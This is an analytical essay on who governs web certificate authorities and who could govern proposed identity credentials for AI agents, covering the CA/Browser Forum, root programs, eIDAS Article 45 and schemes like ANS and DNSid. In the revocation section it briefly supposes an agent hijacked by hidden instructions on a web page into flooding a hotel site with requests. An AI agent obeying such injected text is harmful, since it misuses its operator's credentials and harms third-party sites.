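The working group that maintains them has two classes of voting member, certificate issuers (the CAs) and certificate consumers (the browser makers). In November 2026 the CA/Browser Forum's *Server Certificate Working Group* page listed 54 CAs and ten consumers. The consumers were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera, Brave, Cisco, Comodo Security Solutions, QikFox and the Chinese 360 Browser. Each organisation has one vote, and an organisation that qualifies for both classes has to choose between them. Google, which runs a CA as well as Chrome, votes as a consumer.

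The CA/Browser Forum's *Server Certificate Working Group Charter* requires a ballot to win at least two thirds of the votes cast by issuers and more than half of those cast by consumers. Abstentions don't count. If all 54 CAs voted, 19 of them could block a change, and so could five of the ten consumers. Turnout is usually lower. A ballot in October 2026 drew 27 issuer votes, according to the CA/Browser Forum, and at that turnout ten CAs could block a change.

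Website owners and users have no vote. Anyone can become an "Interested Party" by signing a patent agreement, and can then post to the mailing list and join working groups. EFF, Cloudflare, Akamai, Netflix and ICANN, which coordinates domain names, have this status. The CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws* let the voting members revoke it at their sole discretion. Auditors' organisations can attend meetings as associate members, also without a vote.

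In practice, website owners have to hope that the CAs they pay will represent them, and users have to hope that browser makers will represent them. A CA has a reason to spare its customers trouble, though it also wants to protect its sales. Browser makers want their users to be safe, but they don't have to do the work when a new rule forces a million sites to change their certificates.

A CA loses its vote if no member's browser accepts its current certificates, so the browser makers together decide which CAs can take part. The CAs have no similar power over the browser makers.

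### What each root program decides alone

The bylaws state that the Forum has "no regulatory or industry powers" over its members or anyone else. Its rules bind CAs only because root programs require compliance.

Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) makes this demand and adds that no single organisation, Google included, can grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements. But Google can be stricter than the Forum, and it makes decisions about Chrome's root store at its "sole discretion". From March 2027, CAs will have to offer automated issuance for every type of website certificate that Chrome trusts. If a CA breaks this rule, Chrome will stop accepting new certificates from the affected part of its system 90 days after Google detects the violation. From September 2027, Chrome will normally accept at most two roots from each CA.

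Google also expects a root to bring Chrome's users more value than risk, and measures value mainly by how much websites use the root's certificates. This could disadvantage a new non-profit CA with few customers. A similar test for agent issuers would favour those that already served large companies.

CAs do get some say. Chrome Security's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025) reports that Google sent a draft of version 1.6 to the CAs in its store in November 2024. Nineteen of them replied with 98 comments, and eight sent another 21 after Google revised the text. Google changed the draft again before publishing it in February 2025. Google didn't have to win a vote, though, and the consultation didn't include the CAs' customers.

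A discussion in May 2026 shows that the Forum's authority does not extend to exempting certificates from public logging. Members were considering certificates that use ML-DSA, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and some worried about the effect on the public certificate logs. Gurleen Grewal of Google asked whether exempting these certificates from logging would help. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-05-21 Minutes of the Server Certificate Working Group* (2026), Trevoli Ponds-White of Amazon replied that logging was a matter for root program policy. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt added that each program would have to make the exemption itself.

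It makes little practical difference to a CA whether a rule comes from the CA/Browser Forum or from Chrome, because almost no one would buy a certificate that fails in Chrome. On a podcast from the CA Sectigo, Callan and Soroko (2026) observed that a Chrome requirement has "the same power" as a Baseline Requirement, because all CAs end up complying.

### The fight over certificate lifetimes

For nearly a decade, browser makers have pushed for certificates that expire sooner. In February 2017, when a certificate could last 39 months, Google proposed a limit of about 13 months. Helme's *Ballot SC22* counts one CA in favour, Let's Encrypt, and 24 against. The browser makers were divided. The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Unlikely To Vote For 1 Year Certificate Ballot* quotes Microsoft's representative, who thought it was right to shorten certificate lifetimes but that the proposed limit was too short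 to be workable. Members then compromised on 825 days.

In 2019, Google's Ryan Sleevi proposed another ballot, this time to limit certificate lifetimes to about a year, and representatives of Apple and Let's Encrypt endorsed it. They first argued that when a CA misread or misapplied the rules, the effects lasted too long. A CA could reuse a domain check for 825 days and then issue a certificate that lasted another 825, so a mistaken check could still affect users 1,650 days (about four and a half years) later. Shorter lifetimes would also make it harder for a CA to avoid a new rule by backdating certificates.

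All seven browser makers that voted supported the ballot. Among the CAs, 11 voted yes, 20 voted no and two abstained, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). To pass, the ballot needed yes votes from 21 of the 31 CAs that did not abstain.

In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained Entrust's vote against the ballot. He complained that its supporters had listed hypothetical security problems without thoroughly analyzing the benefits, and he cited surveys of website owners. DigiCert had received 545 responses from its customers, according to an email quoted by Sleevi (2019) in *Ballot SC22*. Bailey reported that 81% of respondents opposed the ballot and 70% used no automation to replace their certificates.

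This was the closest website owners came to a vote, though DigiCert's customers were not typical, since Let's Encrypt already served far more sites with 90-day certificates. A later message from Sleevi quoted a participant who instead took the responses as a sign of how dysfunctional many companies' certificate management was. Both readings are reasonable, because the change would have caused these customers real work, and their certificate management would also have left them slow to react in an emergency.

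The CAs' victory lasted about five months. In February 2020 Apple told a Forum meeting that its software would reject any website certificate issued from 1 September that lasted more than 398 days. CAs could still sell two-year certificates after that date, but sites using them would fail on iPhones. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and by July the Forum had written it into the Baseline Requirements. The 2019 vote had decided only whether the Forum's document would include the limit, and a single root program with enough users could impose it on everyone regardless of the vote.

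In 2025 the browser makers got a much larger cut in certificate lifetimes through the Forum itself. Clint Wilson of Apple proposed reducing the limit in stages from 398 days to 47, with endorsements from Google, Mozilla and Sectigo. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstentions. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the only certificate consumers to vote, all voted yes. The change took effect on 16 May 2025, according to Zacharopoulos's *Results of Review Period* (2025).

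The ballot also shortens how long a CA can reuse a domain check. The table gives both limits and their sum, which is how old a check could be when the last certificate based on it expires. The lifetimes are from *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025).

| Date of issue | Longest certificate | Longest reuse of a domain check | Oldest check still in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2019 | 825 days | 825 days | 1,650 days |
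| Just before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

If certificates can last at most 47 days, a site needs about eight a year, each with a fresh domain check. Few administrators will want to do that by hand, so the limit more or less forces them to automate.

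Six of the CAs that voted no in 2019 voted yes in 2025: Certum, D-TRUST, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, Izenpe and SwissSign. Entrust, SECOM and TWCA moved from no to abstaining. These CAs may have learned from Apple that a no vote would achieve nothing. But automation had also become much more common by 2025, and the new schedule gave customers four years to prepare. The vote counts don't show which reason mattered more.

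Negotiation probably affected the timing. Apple's first draft, from October 2024, would have cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 45 days in 2027, two years before the final schedule cuts it to 47. CAs can't veto a limit that a large browser maker is determined to impose, but they can persuade the browser maker to phase it in more slowly, and they know more about what will break.

### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

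The strongest challenge to the browser makers' control has come from the EU. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identities and signatures, created qualified website certificates. Like Extended Validation certificates, they name the person or company behind a site. National supervisors approve the CAs that issue them and publish lists of the approved CAs. But browsers gave the certificates no special display, so few site owners had a reason to buy one.

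In June 2021 the European Commission proposed to change this by requiring browsers to recognise qualified certificates and show the owner's name. European CAs that supported the plan objected to letting a few American browser makers decide whether certificates that met EU law were good enough.

Mozilla and EFF opposed it, and several hundred security researchers signed an open letter against it in November 2023. Their case depended on the combined effect of two clauses. The first obliged browsers to recognise the certificates, and the second barred anyone from imposing mandatory requirements on those certificates beyond the ones in the regulation.

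If recognition meant accepting a certificate for encrypted connections, browsers would have to trust every CA that any of the 27 member states approved. They couldn't require those CAs to use public logs, for example, or remove a careless one on their own judgement. A trusted CA can issue a certificate for any domain, so a government that controlled one could obtain a false certificate for a foreign email service and intercept its users' traffic anywhere in the EU.

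The Commission replied that the certificates were meant to identify who ran a website, not to encrypt traffic or help governments read it. It pointed out that the issuing CAs face audits and official supervision, and said browser makers would remain free to protect connections as they saw fit. The critics answered that this wasn't written in the articles themselves.

Negotiators kept both clauses but added safeguards, and the revised regulation entered into force in May 2024. Its preamble states that the duty to recognise these certificates doesn't affect browser makers' freedom to choose how they secure connections, check domains and encrypt traffic. The Commission issued a statement with the same interpretation. This makes the worst case much less likely, although a preamble can only guide how a law is interpreted and can't override its articles.

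A new Article 45a also lets a browser maker take precautionary measures if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the integrity of particular certificates. The browser maker must notify in writing the Commission, the national supervisor, the CA and the certificate's holder. The supervisor then investigates. If it decides not to withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

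This would probably have been enough for DigiNotar, because a browser maker can act first and explain afterwards. It would have worked poorly for TrustCor, which browser makers dropped because of its associations, without evidence that it had issued a false certificate. The article also doesn't name a penalty for a browser maker that refuses a supervisor's request, so it doesn't settle the hardest kind of disagreement.

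The European standards body ETSI has since described a way to avoid most of the conflict. A site can keep an ordinary certificate for its encrypted connection and publish a separate qualified certificate linked to the first. The browser uses the qualified certificate only to display the owner's name, so the CA that issued it doesn't need a place in the browser's root store. Browsers must still recognise qualified certificates by law. Under this arrangement, a bad CA could mislead people about who owns a site but couldn't intercept their traffic.

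Article 45 lets an outside authority question a browser maker's decision to distrust a CA, a check that browser makers otherwise lack. But that authority is a supervisor belonging to a state that may want to protect the CA or read people's messages. A reviewer with neither interest would be preferable, but neither the Forum nor the regulation provides one.

### Chrome's rule on client authentication

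Every website certificate lists the purposes for which its holder may use it. Until recently, most CAs by default included both server authentication, which lets a website prove its name to visitors, and client authentication, which lets the holder prove its name when it connects to another server.

In February 2025 Google announced that Chrome would accept only CA systems dedicated to server authentication. According to Let's Encrypt's *Chrome Root Program v1.6 and Client Certificates*, new website certificates from the roots in Chrome's store could list only that purpose from 15 June 2026.

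Keeping the two purposes apart improves security. David Benjamin, who said he was not speaking for Chrome's root program, explained in an IETF discussion quoted by Andrei (2025) that the listed purposes prevent attacks that use a credential meant for one protocol in another. Sharing roots between different uses also makes them harder to change. Payment terminals that relied on the same roots as websites slowed the retirement of the SHA-1 hash function because their owners couldn't easily update them.

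CAs acted before the deadline. Ristić reports in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* that DigiCert and Sectigo stopped issuing client certificates months early. Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, began rejecting most requests for them in November 2025, according to its *Client Authentication Certificates (clientAuth) Deprecation* (2025).

Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) attributes its own withdrawal of client authentication to Chrome's rule. Let's Encrypt removed it from its default certificates in February 2026 but kept a separate option for people who needed more time. From 13 May, only accounts that had already used that option could request another certificate through it, according to *Upcoming Let’s Encrypt Profile Changes On May 13* (2026). The option closed on 8 July, although it had originally been due to close in May. These certificates lasted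 90 days, so the last of them expired in early October.

Let's Encrypt could offer the extra weeks because Google had extended its deadline in February 2026, giving CAs until 15 March 2027 to stop putting client authentication in website certificates. Any intermediate CA certificate disclosed since June 2026, however, has to be for server authentication only. DigiCert then delayed its own deadline too. After a Forum meeting in 2025, it had announced that it would stop completely on 1 March 2026 (DigiCert, 2025), but a later notice refers to 1 March 2027. Let's Encrypt did not reopen its option.

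The change doesn't affect people who use certificates only for their websites, but it has disrupted some less visible systems. Andrei wrote that service operators were "scrambling" to find where they relied on public client certificates. *Extended Key Usage and Mutual TLS in EPP* (AlBanna, 2026) describes one such place, the connections that companies selling domain names use to log in to the registries that manage those names.

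### What the change means for an agent

Suppose the hobbyist has a Let's Encrypt certificate for agent.example and wants his agent to present it to hotel.example through mutual TLS, in which both sides show certificates. The hotel's software follows the signatures up to a root it accepts, then checks whether the certificate lists client authentication as a purpose. It doesn't, so by default the software rejects the certificate, even though the name, dates and signatures are correct.

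Neither Chrome's rule nor the end of Let's Encrypt's client option affects Web Bot Auth. When the hotel's server fetches the key directory, the hotel is the client and agent.example is the server, so the hobbyist needs a certificate for server authentication.

The hotel could configure its software to ignore the missing purpose, but it would give up a safeguard for a few unfamiliar visitors. The hobbyist could also sign a client certificate himself. The hotel could then recognize the same key when he used it again, but it would have no outside confirmation that the key belonged to agent.example.

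Let's Encrypt suggests private CAs for many uses of client authentication. These suit a company that controls both ends of a connection, but a hotel has no reason to install a visitor's own root. DigiCert reports that Chrome's team recommended the X9 PKI, a separate system that DigiCert offers for uses such as client authentication. An agent could use X9 too, but only at sites that had chosen to accept its root.

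Google's policy explicitly doesn't apply to public client certificates, and a CA is free to issue them from roots outside Chrome's store. But the CA would have to pay for a second system and then persuade each group of servers to trust it. Previously, servers could use the list of CAs that browser makers maintained for websites. Nobody maintains an equivalent list for clients, and such a list is also the main thing missing for agents.

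The Forum has begun to discuss whether to fill the gap with separate baseline rules for public client certificates. Unmitigated Risk's *The WebPKI and Client Authentication Are at a Crossroads* describes the first serious conversation, which began when Nick France of Sectigo asked members for concrete uses. But the Forum may be the wrong place to write these rules. In *Server Cert WG name* (2025), when someone suggested a working group on the subject, a participant objected that neither browsers nor CAs use these certificates, so the membership rules would shut out the people who cared most. In *Slightly off topic* (2026), Martijn Katerbarg of Sectigo said that Apple's and Microsoft's root programs support client authentication only as part of their rules for email and website certificates.

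The same objection applies to agent credentials, because the websites that would check them have no voting class in the Forum. Cloudflare, which checks more agent credentials than almost anyone, is an Interested Party, a status that carries no vote.

### Security gains and concentrated power

Browser makers can fairly claim that their pressure has made the web safer. Most CAs voted against limiting certificates to one year, and users got that protection only because Apple imposed the limit on its own. Google's insistence on public logs let outsiders catch backdated and unrequested certificates. Compulsory automation will probably help small sites most, since they have the fewest staff to keep track of expiry dates.

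Some measurements support the case for shorter lifetimes. Zane Ma and colleagues, whose research the 2025 ballot cites, studied certificates that remain valid when a domain has changed hands or a former hosting company still has the private key. They estimated in 2023 that cutting the limit from 398 days to 90 would reduce this exposure by about 75%. That partly answers Bailey's complaint about missing analysis. But the estimate is of opportunities for impersonation, and nobody knows how many attacks the shorter limits have prevented.

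Very few organisations now have the power to bring about these improvements. Seven browser makers voted in 2019 and four in 2025. Smaller browsers often rely on one of the large companies' root stores, and Chrome alone accounts for well over half of browsing. Of the four, only Mozilla is owned by a non-profit, and most of its income comes from a search agreement with Google.

Website owners need certificates that work in every major browser, so a CA has to satisfy all four root programs, and any one of them can ruin its business. This pushes CAs towards the strictest rule on each subject, which is good for security when that rule is sensible. But a CA that thinks a rule is mistaken can't avoid it by turning to a more lenient program.

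Agent issuers would be in a different position because no single company could shut them out completely. A hotel behind one delivery network needs only that network to accept an agent's credential, so an issuer that Cloudflare rejected could still be useful at sites on Amazon's network. But if the networks accepted different issuers, the hobbyist might need several credentials, and the networks would have less reason to agree on common rules than browser makers had.

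The browser makers' interests have also been unusually close to their users' when deciding which CAs to trust. Google gains nothing when someone intercepts a Chrome user's connection to a bank. But Google had little use for client authentication, which others relied on, and it withdrew support, then extended the deadline after the problems became clear. Google and Microsoft also make AI agents, so if they chose which agent issuers to trust, they would be deciding on access for their competitors.

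## Proposed issuers for agents and who would govern them

Let's Encrypt no longer offers client certificates, so anyone who wants websites to check agents' certificates has to find another issuer. GoDaddy, DigiCert, the domain company Identity Digital and the small firm CyberSecAI have each proposed a way to identify agents. None of the four designs is an IETF standard. DigiCert's is a commercial product, and the other three are drafts that individuals posted to the IETF, which anyone can do. Web Bot Auth is further along because an IETF working group has adopted its signing draft, but it isn't a finished standard either.

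### GoDaddy's Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) links an agent to a domain and gives each version of the agent its own name, such as ans://v1.0.0.agent.example. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes the registration process. The agent owner's software sends a registration authority the domain, a version number, at least one address where the agent answers requests, and a public key. The authority checks that the owner controls the domain with an ACME challenge, much as Let's Encrypt does.

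He then gets two certificates. One is an ordinary website certificate, which he can supply himself instead. The other names the exact version of the agent and comes from a private CA, because the CA/Browser Forum forbids such names in public website certificates. The authority records the registration in a public log and gives him entries to add to his DNS.

His agent can present the second certificate to hotel.example through mutual TLS. This fills the gap that Let's Encrypt left, but only at hotels that have installed the private CA's root. The design also suits agents that offer services to other agents better than agents that browse. A hobbyist whose agent only visits websites would still have to set up an address where it can receive requests, even though nobody needs to send it any.

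Courtney and colleagues want developer tools to reduce registration to one command, so that it is easier to register again after each change to an agent. They expect an authority to handle 1,000 registrations an hour, but a million hobbyists who each changed their agents once a month would send about 1,400. The log records which version a hobbyist declared and when, but the hobbyist could change the program without telling anyone.

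Using an open-weight model doesn't prevent an agent from being registered, since the authority doesn't ask about the model. Registering with GoDaddy requires a developer key from the company, according to its documentation. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents*, the public page for its registry, lists no price, and Courtney and colleagues leave fees to a later paper.

GoDaddy runs the registry and the log, and its public CA signs website certificates for agents that don't bring their own. The registry page attributes the version certificates to "the ANS private CA" without naming who holds its root key. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that if one company runs both the registration authority and the log, and is compromised, it could forge entries with no independent check. They propose publishing the log's fingerprints on a ledger the company doesn't control, and eventually letting agents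 use one company's registration authority with another's log.

ANS also has a rule for lapsed domains, which Web Bot Auth lacks. If the new owner of agent.example registers an agent there, the authority must revoke the hobbyist's old registration.

Independent monitors also compare each agent's DNS records and published description with the log. The authority is not allowed to act on one monitor's report alone. When enough monitors agree, it checks their evidence and publishes a "suppression", and directories that follow the log then drop the agent. The authority can reverse a suppression but not a revocation. These checks detect only records that no longer match, so an agent that copied every price on the hotel's site would pass.

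The Agent Name Service (ANS) joined the Linux Foundation in November 2026. Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, counts eleven organisations involved, including Cloudflare, DigiCert and Salesforce. Rudra also reports that AGNTCY, another of the foundation's projects, can check ANS identities in its directory of agents. MuleSoft's *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS* explains how companies can register agents from MuleSoft's software, but MuleSoft belongs to Salesforce, one of the project's backers. Neither integration is evidence that any shop or hotel treats a registered agent better than an unregistered one.

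### DNSid

Identity Digital launched DNSid in April 2026 and markets it as "Birth Certificates for AI Agents" (Domain Name Wire, *Identity Digital to offer birth certificates for AI agents*, 2026). In July, Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, joined the advisory council of the division that develops it, a week after leaving Google (Constantin, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, 2026). The other advisers include a former technology chief of ICANN and a former head of Akamai (Domain Name Wire, 2026). Their reputations may help the proposal get considered, but they give it no formal standing.

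*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) proposes a system meant to show who is accountable for an agent, even one that its operator retired years ago. The operator publishes and signs a short DNS record under the agent's name. The record gives the domain of the accountable person or organisation, and links to their public keys, the agent's own keys, a status page and an entry in a permanent log. The operator and the agent both sign the first log entry, so nobody can claim somebody else's agent.

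No certificate authority takes part, so no one has to hold a new root key. A hotel that checks the record relies on the DNS and on the ordinary website certificates that protect the linked pages.

The hobbyist qualifies, because the accountable party may be an individual and the model doesn't matter. If he rents an agent on somebody's platform, however, the platform is the accountable party and he doesn't appear in the credential. If he uses his own domain, he can stay fairly private, since the hotel sees agent.example and learning his name may take a request to the registrar or a legal order. The strength of this accountability depends on the registrar's records. Registrars generally confirm that an email address or phone number works, which is a much weaker check than inspecting a passport.

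His main expense would be the domain. He also needs a log that will accept his entries, but Ihsanullah doesn't choose one, so its price is unknown. Ihsanullah writes that accountability and privacy are strongest when each agent has its own domain, though an operator may put several agents under one. At $10 each, domains for five agents would cost $50 a year. Identity Digital (2026) calls DNSid neutral, but by its own account it operates the world's largest portfolio of domain endings, and it would profit if operators bought a domain for each agent.

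The operator controls revocation, because he signs the log entry and controls the status page. This works well for a stolen key, but it doesn't stop a scraper, because the scraper's operator won't revoke his own agent. Anyone else who wanted to stop it would have to get the domain suspended. So far there is little public evidence that sites check DNSid records.

### The X.509 agent profile

Sharif, of CyberSecAI, would keep the familiar certificate format and add a block of information about the agent. The block must contain the agent's trust level, its permitted actions, the organisation that owns it and the platform that manages it. Each CA that issued the certificates would set its own price and hold its own root. The specification is not evidence that any CA issues these certificates.

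An agent at level 0 should only read. Level 1 adds searching, level 2 adds sending messages and changing records, and level 3 adds payments. Level 4 covers drastic actions such as deleting data, which need a person's approval. The hobbyist's agent would need level 1 to search for a room and level 3 to pay for it.

Using an open-weight model wouldn't disqualify him, but the profile is written for agents owned by an organisation that has authorised their payments. He could ask a CA to accept his own name as the organisation, but the CA could refuse.

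The certificate may also include the address of a kill switch, which stops the agent when an authorised person sends it a signed request. If the platform can't reach that address, it must treat the agent as revoked. This is a cautious rule for an agent that controls machinery, but it lets an attacker stop a hobbyist's agent by knocking one web address offline. The switch doesn't protect outsiders from a dishonest operator who runs his own platform, since he can ignore it.

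### DigiCert's agent passports

DigiCert sells its system to companies that have lost track of their agents. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview* describes an "AI Agent Passport" that can list the systems an agent may use, the operations it may perform, how sensitive the data it handles may be, the organisation that owns it and a named person responsible for it. The customer's staff supply much of this information. A DigiCert gateway then intercepts the agent's traffic, checks the passport and permits or blocks each action.

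The customer also sets the conditions under which the software automatically revokes a passport or ends a session. This is reasonable inside a company, which owns the agents and suffers the consequences of a mistaken shutdown. DigiCert mentions a public registry and says passports work across organisations, but a hotel with no connection to DigiCert would have to adopt its system before a passport was of any use there.

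The overview invites readers to book a demonstration and gives no price. It names SPIRE, an open-source program, as the central certificate authority but doesn't specify who holds the root key in each installation. Its customer evidence is a quotation from an executive at the software company UKG, who calls the product "a promising approach". The design doesn't exclude open-weight models, but the product isn't intended for a hobbyist with one agent at home.

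### Trust levels bring back the issuer's judgement

When a CA checks a domain, it looks for a random value that is either present or absent, so two competent CAs will reach the same answer. Trust levels leave more to the CA's judgement. Sharif's level 2 requires "additional verification", which may include screening against sanctions lists, checking the owner or applying an organisation's policy. One CA might read a company register while another only searches for a name on a list, and the hotel's software would find the same level 2 in both certificates.

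A CA that sells these certificates has an incentive to be generous to large customers and little incentive to spend time on hobbyists. It also has to decide what evidence individuals can provide instead of company documents.

Courtney and colleagues would not grade agents at basic registration, but they expect other companies to score the agents in the log. An agent's identity score would rise if it had a website certificate that verifies the organisation behind the site, or a legal entity identifier, a code used mainly by companies. Security audits would count towards another part of the score. Individuals could offer biometric proof instead, but a hobbyist who registered only a domain would start with a score near the bottom. Competing scorers might rate the hobbyist differently, but a lenient one would help only at sites that had chosen it.

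GoDaddy promises on its registry page that there will be "no more uncertainty about who operates an agent or what it actually does", but basic registration establishes only who controls a domain.

Sites need more information before they accept a payment than before they show a price. A credential could list facts, such as that the issuer checked a passport on a certain date or that the operator has left a $100 deposit, and each site could decide whether those facts are enough. Somebody would still have to check them, but the issuer wouldn't have to grade the operator.

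### Why nobody can set one rule for agents

A CA's certificates are commercially useful only if all four big browser makers accept them, so any one of the four can ruin a CA by rejecting its certificates.

Each delivery network that accepts an issuer adds to the share of websites where an agent can use its credential. Suppose network i handles a share wᵢ of websites, aᵢ is 1 if it accepts the issuer and 0 if not, and sᵢ is the share of its sites that admit the agent once they recognise it. The share of websites where the credential works is the sum of wᵢaᵢsᵢ over all networks, counting each site without a network as a very small network. If only Cloudflare, with about 20% of websites, accepted a new issuer, and half of its sites admitted the agent, the credential would work at about 10% of websites.

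This also means that no single decision can remove a dishonest issuer. If Cloudflare dropped one, other networks would still accept its credentials until they dropped it too, and small sites that run their own servers might go on accepting them for years.

The term sᵢ has no real counterpart on the web. Chrome users see no warning when they visit a site whose certificate comes from a CA that Chrome accepts, whereas a delivery network that accepts an agent issuer has only established whose agent is making a request. The network can push agents to sign their requests by blocking those that don't, but it can't make a hotel want to serve them. It can raise sᵢ mainly through its default settings.

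### Who could keep the list of issuers

Somebody still has to decide which issuers deserve belief, and sites won't each investigate them. The table compares five candidates for the job.

| Governor | Whom it could exclude | Who would remove a bad issuer | Who would pay | Voice for small operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery networks | Any issuer, but only from their own customers' sites | Each network, within hours | The networks' customers | None beyond complaints |
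| A forum of issuers and networks | Issuers that can't meet rules written by their competitors | The networks that enforce its rules | Members | None, unless its charter reserves votes |
| A foundation | Issuers its sponsors dislike, unless the charter prevents it | A committee, for sites that use its list | Sponsors, donors or governments | Open meetings, and perhaps elected seats |
| The domain name system under ICANN | People without a domain, or whose registrar suspends it | Nobody at present, though registries can suspend an issuer's name | Domain owners | An advisory committee and one of 16 voting board members |
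| A state | Foreigners, people without papers, political opponents | A regulator or court | Taxpayers | Elections and courts, at best for its own residents |

Content delivery networks could start deciding which issuers to accept right away. They see the traffic, so they would be the first to notice a careless issuer, and site owners already pay them to make this kind of decision. But Cloudflare and Amazon have their own agent businesses, and they have little reason to accept an issuer that only hobbyists use.

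Courtney and colleagues want a body modelled on the CA/Browser Forum to supervise competing registration authorities. The websites that check agents' credentials couldn't all send a delegate, so a few content delivery networks would probably vote on their behalf. A charter could reserve a third class of votes for small sites and independent operators. Even then, the body's decisions would bind issuers only where the networks chose to enforce them.

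ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, has no say in which certificate authorities browsers trust. Copying it would give hobbyists somewhere to get credentials but wouldn't settle who accepts those credentials. The Linux Foundation is also a non-profit, but it hosts projects that companies build together, and those companies usually direct them.

According to Rudra, GoDaddy's staff hold three of the five seats on the ANS steering committee. The project must hold its first election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half the seats or more. On a five-seat committee, each company could hold two seats, so two allied companies could hold four. The same limit applies to companies that sell credentials or run agents as to anyone else.

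Companies can buy a seat more directly at the Agentic AI Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation. Each of its eight Platinum members, the highest tier, has one representative on the technical committee that reviews new projects. In May 2026, Infoblox and GoDaddy said that no small group of vendors should control how agents are named or verified (TechIntelPro's *Infoblox and GoDaddy Support Open Standards for AI Agent Discovery* (2026)). ANS's open meetings are a step towards that goal, but its present committee doesn't yet meet it.

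The case for the domain name system is that its institutions already exist. Workshop slides from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026) point to ICANN, registrars, dispute resolution and abuse reporting. GoDaddy's summit slides (2026) describe ANS as subject to the existing governance of ICANN, the IETF and the CA/Browser Forum. That overstates the oversight, because the IETF hasn't endorsed the draft, and Courtney and colleagues themselves note that the Forum's limits on certificate lifetimes don't apply to ANS's version certificates.

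ICANN's best-known dispute process lets trademark owners challenge names that others registered in bad faith, and its contracts require registrars to act on phishing and malware. Neither would help decide whether an issuer checks passports properly. The operators of country domains such as .uk also mostly set their own rules. Suspending a domain would affect more than the agent. A hobbyist whose agent requested too many pages could lose his email and website.

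States could pay for identity checks that no free issuer can afford, and people can challenge states' decisions in court. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Estonia plans to give agents digital identities. The article also describes China's first national standard for connecting agents, which has seven parts and is meant to create a "closed-loop system" with unified identity management for all agents.

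Estonia already issues electronic identity cards to its residents, and an agent's credential linked to one might cost a hobbyist almost nothing. If China required its credential for going online, an operator whom the authorities disliked could lose access to every Chinese site at once. In either country, the hobbyist would also need foreign sites to recognise the credential. Browser makers' resistance to Article 45 suggests that private companies won't readily accept a list of issuers that a government controls.

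A foundation looks like the best keeper of the list, with the networks enforcing it. Its charter would have to limit companies that run agents, sell credentials or filter traffic to a combined minority of seats. Governments could contribute money without choosing the issuers, much as Reid and colleagues suggest for the issuer itself. Nobody can compel the networks to follow the list, but they could promise to publish their reasons when they depart from it. They seem unlikely to agree to this while they can make the same decisions alone. Cloudflare's support for ANS and for the Linux Foundation's (2026) work on DNS-AID, a system for finding agents, shows only that it is willing to take part in shared projects.

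### Who should revoke a misbehaving agent's credential

Suppose the hobbyist's agent reads a page containing an attacker's hidden instructions and requests hotel.example's rates 200,000 times overnight. The hotel or its content delivery network can block the agent within seconds without the issuer's permission. Revocation matters for sites the agent hasn't visited yet.

The issuer should revoke a credential when something it certified stops being true, for example because the key was stolen or the domain has a new owner. But it is badly placed to judge an agent's conduct, for much the same reasons that a CA is badly placed to police websites. Some complaints will also come from sites that don't want agents comparing their prices. If the issuer revoked credentials on request, any such site could get an agent blocked on every site that requires the credential.

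Signed requests could provide limited evidence. A minimal Web Bot Auth signature can be replayed, so the hotel could attach one real signature to 200,000 invented requests. If each signature also covered the page requested and a value that the agent never reused, the hotel could prove how many requests had come from the holder of the key. It still couldn't show whether the hobbyist, a thief or the hidden instructions were to blame.

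If everything were left to individual sites, someone testing stolen passwords could move on whenever a site blocked him, and each new site would have to detect him for itself. The issuer should be able to suspend a credential quickly for serious attacks of this kind.

The issuer could adapt ANS's procedure for mismatched records for this. It would need reports from several independent sites, with evidence it could check, and would begin with a reversible suspension. Sites on one delivery network should count as one source if they all rely on that network's bot detection, because a single faulty filter could make them all complain. Sites and networks should handle ordinary nuisances, such as ignoring robots.txt or requesting too many pages, because they can slow an agent down without cutting it off everywhere.

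Revoking an agent's credential doesn't ban the person who runs it. Under ANS, an operator can revoke a faulty version and register a corrected one. The hobbyist would need the same option once he had fixed his agent, but a determined attacker would also use it, or buy another domain for $10.

### What an appeal would need

The issuer should tell the hobbyist at once what his agent is accused of doing, when and at which sites, and show him the evidence. Without that, he can't tell a false accusation from a bug he needs to fix. The suspension should end after a fixed time, perhaps a week, unless a reviewer confirms it. Otherwise an issuer with a backlog could keep him locked out without ever deciding his case.

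The reviewer shouldn't work for the issuer, a delivery network or a company that runs agents. Courtney and colleagues leave dispute arbitration to a later paper, so ANS has no such reviewer yet. Biometric Update reports that the American Arbitration Association has launched a protocol for disputes over agents' transactions, with a coalition that includes Google and IBM. The protocol would suit a dispute over a failed booking better than one over a revoked credential, but an issuer's terms could also name an outside arbitrator. The fee would have to be small, and refundable if the hobbyist won.

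Short-lived credentials complicate appeals, because the issuer can in effect decide a case by not renewing the credential while the appeal is still open. The issuer could instead give the hobbyist a credential limited to a few dozen requests a day while he waits. He could still use it to look for a hotel, but it would be of very little use to someone testing stolen passwords.

Appeals would also be expensive by the standards of a free issuer. If 100,000 people held credentials, 1% of them appealed each year, and each appeal took $50 of labor, appeals would cost $50,000 a year, or 50 cents per holder. Let's Encrypt spends less than one cent per website. An issuer that suspended people only for serious attacks would have fewer appeals to pay for.

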